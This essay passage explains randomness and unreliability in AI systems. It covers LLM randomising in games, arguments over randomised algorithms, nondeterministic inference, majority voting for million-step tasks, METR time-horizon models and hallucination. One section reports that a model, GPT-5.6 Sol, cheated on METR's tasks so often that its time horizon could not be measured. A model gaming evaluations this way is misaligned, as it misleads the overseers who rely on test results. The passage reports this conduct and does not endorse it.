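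*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models, though none was its company's strongest. Foster first asked them to follow nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, with and without a random number generator. They also played a matching game in which one side's prize for a particular match varied. Raising that prize shouldn't change how often the player who receives it picks that option, because a player's ideal mix depends on the opponent's prizes. But without the generator, the models picked it 95% to 99.7% of the time when the prize was highest, much like the people in an earlier experiment.

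| Model | Average error without the generator (percentage points) | Average error with it | Could an opponent profit in the game when the generator was available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Not detectably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | Not detectably |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | Yes |

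The errors with the generator are about as small as perfect randomising would produce in samples of this size. But in the game the models could choose whether to use it, and Gemma did so in only 7% of decisions when the prize was raised. Against four of the models, an informed opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than against the ideal strategy.

Showing the models their own earlier choices made them balance their choices too evenly, as people do. When asked to choose evenly between two options ten times, Gemma picked each exactly five times in all 48 sequences. Fair coin tosses would split evenly in about 12 of the 48.

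*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomise more when the instructions tell them that this is the best strategy. They sensibly stop when they face a weak opponent whose pattern they can exploit. Poor randomising isn't a basic limit on AI, since a developer can supply a random number generator and require the model to use it. If developers don't do this, an opponent who learns one copy's habits may be able to exploit thousands of other copies.

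### Whether randomness helps a mind think

Engineers also use randomness where there is no opponent. *Why Be Random?* gives the example of AlphaZero, which chooses partly at random which moves to explore, and asks whether this is just a convenient shortcut. Yudkowsky argues in *Worse Than Random* that randomness has no power of its own and helps only when the alternative is unusually bad.

Yudkowsky's main example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. Someone who keeps trying 0-0-0-0 will probably never open it, so trying combinations at random is a great improvement. Trying them in order is better still, taking about 80,000 attempts on average because no combination is repeated. Random guessing takes 160,000 on average, and has a 37% chance of failing even after that many. It beats repeating one guess only because the lock's combination stays the same, and anyone who knows this can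 do better by not repeating attempts.

The general argument is short. If choosing A has an expected value of U(A) and choosing B has U(B), then choosing A with probability p gives:

p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B) ≤ the larger of U(A) and U(B)

At least one fixed choice is therefore as good as any random mixture. Jaynes held the related view that every randomised method has a non-random counterpart that works better but requires more thought. Yudkowsky allows two exceptions, for intelligent opponents and for problems in which using all one's knowledge would take more computing than it saves.

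Some mathematical results seem to contradict this. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky examines a method that combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. It takes a weighted vote and halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the method makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that picks its answer at random, in proportion to the weights, makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. With 16 experts and 20 mistakes by the best one, the limits are about 58 and 33 mistakes.

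Yudkowsky replies that these limits are for the worst case, as if an adversary who knows the method had chosen the questions. The random version has a better limit only because the proof assumes that the adversary can't see its random bits. On ordinary problems, Yudkowsky expects the non-random version to make fewer mistakes.

In a reply reprinted in *Can noise have power?*, Aaronson accepts that randomness never helps on average when the probabilities of the inputs are known. But programmers rarely know those probabilities, and they want their programs to work anyway. Suppose a file contains three million bits, and either a third or two-thirds of them are 1s. A fixed procedure might have to read 2,000,001 bits to be certain which it is. Someone who reads 500 bits at random and goes with the majority has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong.

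Bad inputs can also occur without a malicious opponent. The sorting method quicksort picks one item, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item, sorting a million items that are already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. Picking at random takes about 25 million on average, whatever the order. Sorted lists are common, so a programmer who assumes all orders are equally likely could make a serious mistake.

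In *The Power of Noise*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt mostly sides with Aaronson and adds that randomising helps against any opponent better than you. He also points to medical and social experiments. If a coin toss decides who receives a treatment, the researcher doesn't have to know every other factor that might affect the result. A superintelligence with good information about those factors might choose better groups without a coin, but people usually run such experiments because they lack that information.

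The two sides agree about the mathematics and differ mainly over how often a mind knows enough about its problem to do without randomness. Even when random choices help, a good pseudorandom generator is nearly always enough, so thinking would probably be no harder in a world without objective chance.

### Randomised algorithms and the proof that L = BPL

Computer scientists have turned part of this dispute into a precise question: whether P equals BPP. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the set that an algorithm with random bits can solve in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input. Running such an algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make errors as rare as one likes.

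Most researchers believe that P = BPP, which would mean that randomness never saves more than a polynomial amount of time. This would follow if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist. An algorithm could then run once with every possible short seed and take the majority answer. With 20-bit seeds, that would take about a million runs. Aaronson's file of bits is compatible with this, because reading the whole file also takes polynomial time.

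A related question concerns memory. L is the set of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input but not to copy it. BPL is the set of such problems that an algorithm can solve with the same amount of memory if it can also use random bits, runs in polynomial time and is usually right.

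Randomness might help someone explore a maze with little memory. Someone who wanders at random has to remember only where they are, and in a connected maze of 1,000 junctions with at most four corridors each, they will visit every junction within about four million steps on average. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a deterministic method that also needs very little memory. The proof that L = BPL, which OpenAI released in October 2026 among 372 mathematical results found by AI, extends this to every problem in BPL. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls L = BPL one of the great conjectures of its kind short of P = BPP, which the proof doesn't settle.

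The result supports Jaynes's view for algorithms with very little memory, at least if we ignore moderate differences in time and memory. It also supports Aaronson's remark that removing randomness is hard work, since a community of researchers had tried to prove the result. But it doesn't weaken the case for randomness as a defence. A deterministic algorithm can answer every input correctly, even if an adversary chooses the input after studying the algorithm, whereas in rock-paper-scissors every deterministic method loses to an opponent who knows it.

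### Predicting someone who reacts to the forecast

An agent can be hard to predict even if it neither randomises nor resists prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI that always takes the best action according to its own model of the world. It assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of actions in the setting where people have observed the AI. In one example, two different models fit everything an observer has seen a medical AI do, but they lead to opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. More observations in the old setting wouldn't show which treatment the AI will choose, but looking at its model would.

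A different problem arises when agents learn what has been predicted about them. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even in a world of classical physics, no predicting machine could answer every question about its own future. He assumed that the machine is part of the world it predicts, has to store its information physically, and must finish its prediction before the event. A full description of the machine's state would have to include the description itself, and recording it would change the state. If somebody else tells the machine what it will do, this can also change its behaviour. Even if Popper is right, the machine could still predict a great deal about itself, and an outside observer might be able to predict the rest.

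Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person determined to defy a prediction could be unpredictable even if the predictor kept the prediction secret. He assumed that the person has the same data, scientific laws and computing power as the predictor, and so can work out the prediction and then do something else, as Ismael's lamp does. In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that both sides would also need enough time. Each has to finish a calculation that includes the other's reasoning, and it may be impossible for both to finish. A superintelligence that thinks much faster than the person could escape Scriven's argument by keeping its forecast secret, and the person's best defence would then be to toss a coin.

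David Wolpert proved in 2008 that two inference devices can't each predict the other in full. An inference device is anything that can be set up to address a question and then gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose device A can always correctly predict whether B will answer yes or no, and B can do the same for A. Now suppose A is asked whether B will answer yes, and B is asked whether A will answer no. If A answers yes, B must answer yes, which means that A answers no. If A answers no, B must answer no, which means that A answers yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one device must be wrong.

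The proof assumes that any question to A can occur together with any question to B, and that both devices must be right every time. It doesn't depend on chance, the laws of physics or the amount of computing available. It still allows A to predict B perfectly if B can't do the same to A, so a superintelligence could perfectly predict a person, but two superintelligences couldn't both perfectly predict each other.

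## Noise inside artificial minds

An AI system can also be hard to predict because of randomness in the machine itself, rather than in the world. A language model may answer a question correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. Some researchers have argued that this randomness will keep language models from completing long tasks.

### Where the noise comes from

Most of the noise is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can switch this sampling off by always taking the most likely token, or make it repeatable by starting the random number generator from the same seed.

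Answers can still vary with sampling switched off, because computers round their results, which makes the order of a calculation matter. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 in total and rounds to 101. A server usually processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

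In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the changing number of requests, and rewrote the calculations so that this number no longer affected the output. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it. Morph, which sells AI tools for editing code, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

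Luck in training is harder to remove. Engineers start a neural network from random weights and usually show it the training examples in a random order, so two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. Every copy of a finished model has the same weights, so if bad luck left a gap in what the model learned, all the copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

Removing the noise makes a model consistent but not necessarily accurate. A model that answers a question wrongly 30% of the time with sampling on will give the same answer every time with sampling off, whether that answer is right or wrong.

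### Why errors compound and how voting stops them

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that language models are bound to fail at long answers because each new token has some chance of introducing an error. If the chance of an error is e at every step, and errors are independent and permanent, the probability of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable at each step would correctly complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

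The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody ever corrects an error. Suppose three copies of the model attempt each step and the majority decides. The step goes wrong only if at least two copies fail:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.03%. More copies reduce it further, as long as their errors are independent:

| Copies voting on each step | Chance of a wrong step | 1,000 steps all correct | 1 million steps all correct |
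|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | Almost never |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | Almost never |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | More than 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | More than 99.9% | 99% |

These figures hold if the votes are counted perfectly. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). If a single part counts the votes and fails 1% of the time, the result will be wrong at least about 1% of the time, however good the voters are. Von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and taking the value that most of them show. Each operation happens on many wires in parallel, and extra components repeatedly restore agreement within the bundle before errors build up.

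A machine built entirely from unreliable parts can be very reliable, but only if each part fails rarely enough. Von Neumann estimated that, with parts that fail 0.5% of the time, carrying each signal on a bundle of 10,000 wires would reduce the chance of a wrong result to about one in six billion. This design stops working if the parts fail more than about 1% of the time, because errors appear faster than it can remove them.

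### A million steps without an error

Language models need far less redundancy than von Neumann's wires, because ordinary software can count their votes almost perfectly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models that had to write out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

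The new system works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a single move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move.
2. Discard the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format.
3. Keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. Make that move, and give the new position to the next call.

If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability:

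1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of one vote gives it almost no chance of finishing the puzzle, a lead of two gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote multiplies the number of steps such a model can manage by about 1,000. In the chaotic system described earlier, a thousandfold gain in precision added only about ten steps, because a forecaster can't correct errors along the way.

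Meyerson and colleagues also calculated that the voting has to happen at nearly every step. If each call made ten moves, the answers would agree only when all ten matched. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The puzzle is much easier than most long tasks. A short conventional program can solve it, the prompt supplied the strategy, and software could check whether two answers were identical. Meyerson and colleagues point out that they tested how reliably a model carries out a plan, not whether it can think of one. The method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one, which may not be true of a step such as choosing a hypothesis to test. Still, the result refutes the claim that a fixed error rate per step must limit the length of task a language model can complete.

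### Errors that don't cancel

Voting helps much less when the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and on a tenth of those steps every copy makes the same error. Even a million voters would be wrong on 0.1% of steps, so they would complete 1,000 steps in a row without an error only 37% of the time.

The same limit applies to averaging predictions. If n forecasts are equally accurate and free of systematic bias, and the correlation between any two forecasts' errors is ρ, then:

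squared error of the average = squared error of one forecast × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts removes 36% of the squared error, and averaging a million removes only 40%. Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. The ten AI weather models described earlier had very different designs but still shared about 60% of their error by the fifth day.

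Correlated errors appeared even in the Towers of Hanoi. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, two runs never got the same step wrong. But in the full puzzle, unless the software discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones around 0.1%. One step needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

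Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing can't mislead every copy of the model. A different kind of check can work even better. For example, if all the copies misunderstand a programming command in the same way, they will vote for the mistake, but running the program may expose it at once.

### How AI agents fail on longer tasks

Real work rarely consists of a million similar steps, so researchers have also studied how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

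Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

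2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is about 32% as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

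One would expect this pattern if a task consists of many subtasks, failing any of which ruins the whole task, and agents rarely recover from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord noted that this could mean people correct their mistakes, or only that the data mixed people of different abilities.

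Newer results fit the constant rate less well. The table compares it with METR's estimates up to May 2026, as collected in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon implied by a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
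| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

All six models have a shorter 80% horizon than the constant rate implies. But the uncertainty is large, and for four of the models the implied horizon is within METR's 95% range. The six comparisons also aren't independent, because the models attempted much the same tasks.

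In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. The revised formula has an extra number k:

2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 15% as long as the 50% horizon, which agrees better with the 10% to 23% in the table.

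The estimated time horizon at high reliability depends heavily on the choice of formula. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies 37 seconds. METR's own type of curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the revised formula does, and Ord concludes that nobody yet knows which is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

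The failure rate may also only appear to fall. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent's failure rate is constant within each task. The agent gets through an hour of easy work 90% of the time and an hour of hard work 10% of the time, so it completes 50% of one-hour tasks. At two hours, it completes 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. A single constant rate across all tasks would imply 25%, so the failure rate appears to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like those fitted to METR's data can't rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task.

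Tasks do seem to differ in this way. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it completes half its attempts in the mixed group, two-thirds of all its failures are on tasks it never solves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Zhao reports that they found 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures therefore come from something the model can't do rather than from bad luck, so repeating the attempt won't fix them.

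Zhao also had two openly available models carry out the same steps within a shorter and a longer task. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the effect. This is another reason why giving each call only one move worked so well in the Towers of Hanoi, and why one can't predict success at a long task from a step's error rate alone.

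The noise has been shrinking, whichever curve is right. METR's current fit has the 50% horizon doubling about every 129 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. In Ord's revised account, k has hardly changed as models improved, while the failure rate has fallen at every stage of a task. METR's tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure, since only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the relevant abilities in November as getting harder to measure.

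### Whether failures are random or systematic

Cheating has made the measurements harder too. METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A model that cheats whenever it can is failing systematically, so a vote among its copies would probably approve the cheating. Inconsistent failures are more likely to be corrected.

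Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each sort there is. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance comes from the differences between its answers. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". The table shows how this works for a question with one right and one wrong answer, using squared error:

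| Share of answers that are right | Share of the error due to variance | Majority of 101 independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Always wrong |
| 10% | 10% | Almost always wrong |
| 60% | 60% | Right about 98% of the time |
| 90% | 90% | Almost always right |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

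Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual were considerably more incoherent than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Telling the models to think for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

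Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They were less coherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random.

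A model can become more incoherent as its performance improves. In the table, a model that goes from never being right to being right 60% of the time becomes much more incoherent, but it makes fewer mistakes, and a vote among its answers can now remove most of the rest. Some of the trend on the hardest questions may reflect this kind of improvement.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as expected from theory. They warn that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo one action and try another. A coding agent can write ten versions of a program before choosing one, but if it deletes the only copy of a file, generating more answers won't restore it.

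Hägele and colleagues expect from these results that advanced AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited, because the models date from 2025 and the tasks had clear targets that the researchers believe matched what training had rewarded. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that this is a practical concern.

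### Why language models have a minimum loss

Even a model with no internal noise could not predict text perfectly. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their average log loss per token:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one unit of loss is about 1.44 bits. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and the loss approaches 1.69, or 2.4 bits per token. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, and the constant 1.69 accounts for 87% of it.

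The constant is less certain than it looks, so it is weak evidence that language models had little left to gain after 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the original data from a graph, refitted the formula and got 1.82. The figure also depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens, and it is an extrapolation to models of infinite size.

More importantly, the constant measures how unpredictable people's writing is, not how well a model can think. Even a perfect predictor would be unsure which word comes after "My sister lives in", but that uncertainty wouldn't stop it from proving a theorem. Similarly, a model trained on weak players' chess games could never predict all their moves, because players in the same position choose differently. It could still play better than they do, since winning doesn't require predicting their moves.

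A small drop in average loss can also mean a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a solution is correct. If a better model cuts the loss on that token from 3 bits to 0.1, the average falls by only 0.003 bits, but the chance of getting that token right rises from about 12% to 93%.

### Facts that training data cannot supply

Some statements are wrong because the model never had the information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that training produces such errors even when every statement in the data is true. Its main example is birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so a model that didn't see it in training has to guess among 365 days.

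The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many are missing. If many birthdays appear exactly once, for example, chance alone probably left out many others. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds only if the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated and it answers the question, since replying "I don't know" is not an error.

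Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests for discouraging models from answering "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing can only help. If a right answer still scores one point but a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. This would make the model more honest without giving it any new information.

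The limit is irreducible error, because no amount of thought could recover a birthday that left no trace in the training data. It would apply equally to a person who had read the same text. But a model that can search a public register has more information, which may include the missing birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says its analysis also covers models that search, since a search can find nothing, and the model must then choose again between guessing and admitting ignorance.

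A theorem is different from a birthday because its truth follows from axioms that the model may already have. An earlier mathematical treatment of hallucination by Kalai and Santosh Vempala doesn't make this distinction. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the treatment defines facts as whatever appears in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By that definition, a correct proof of a new theorem would be a hallucination.
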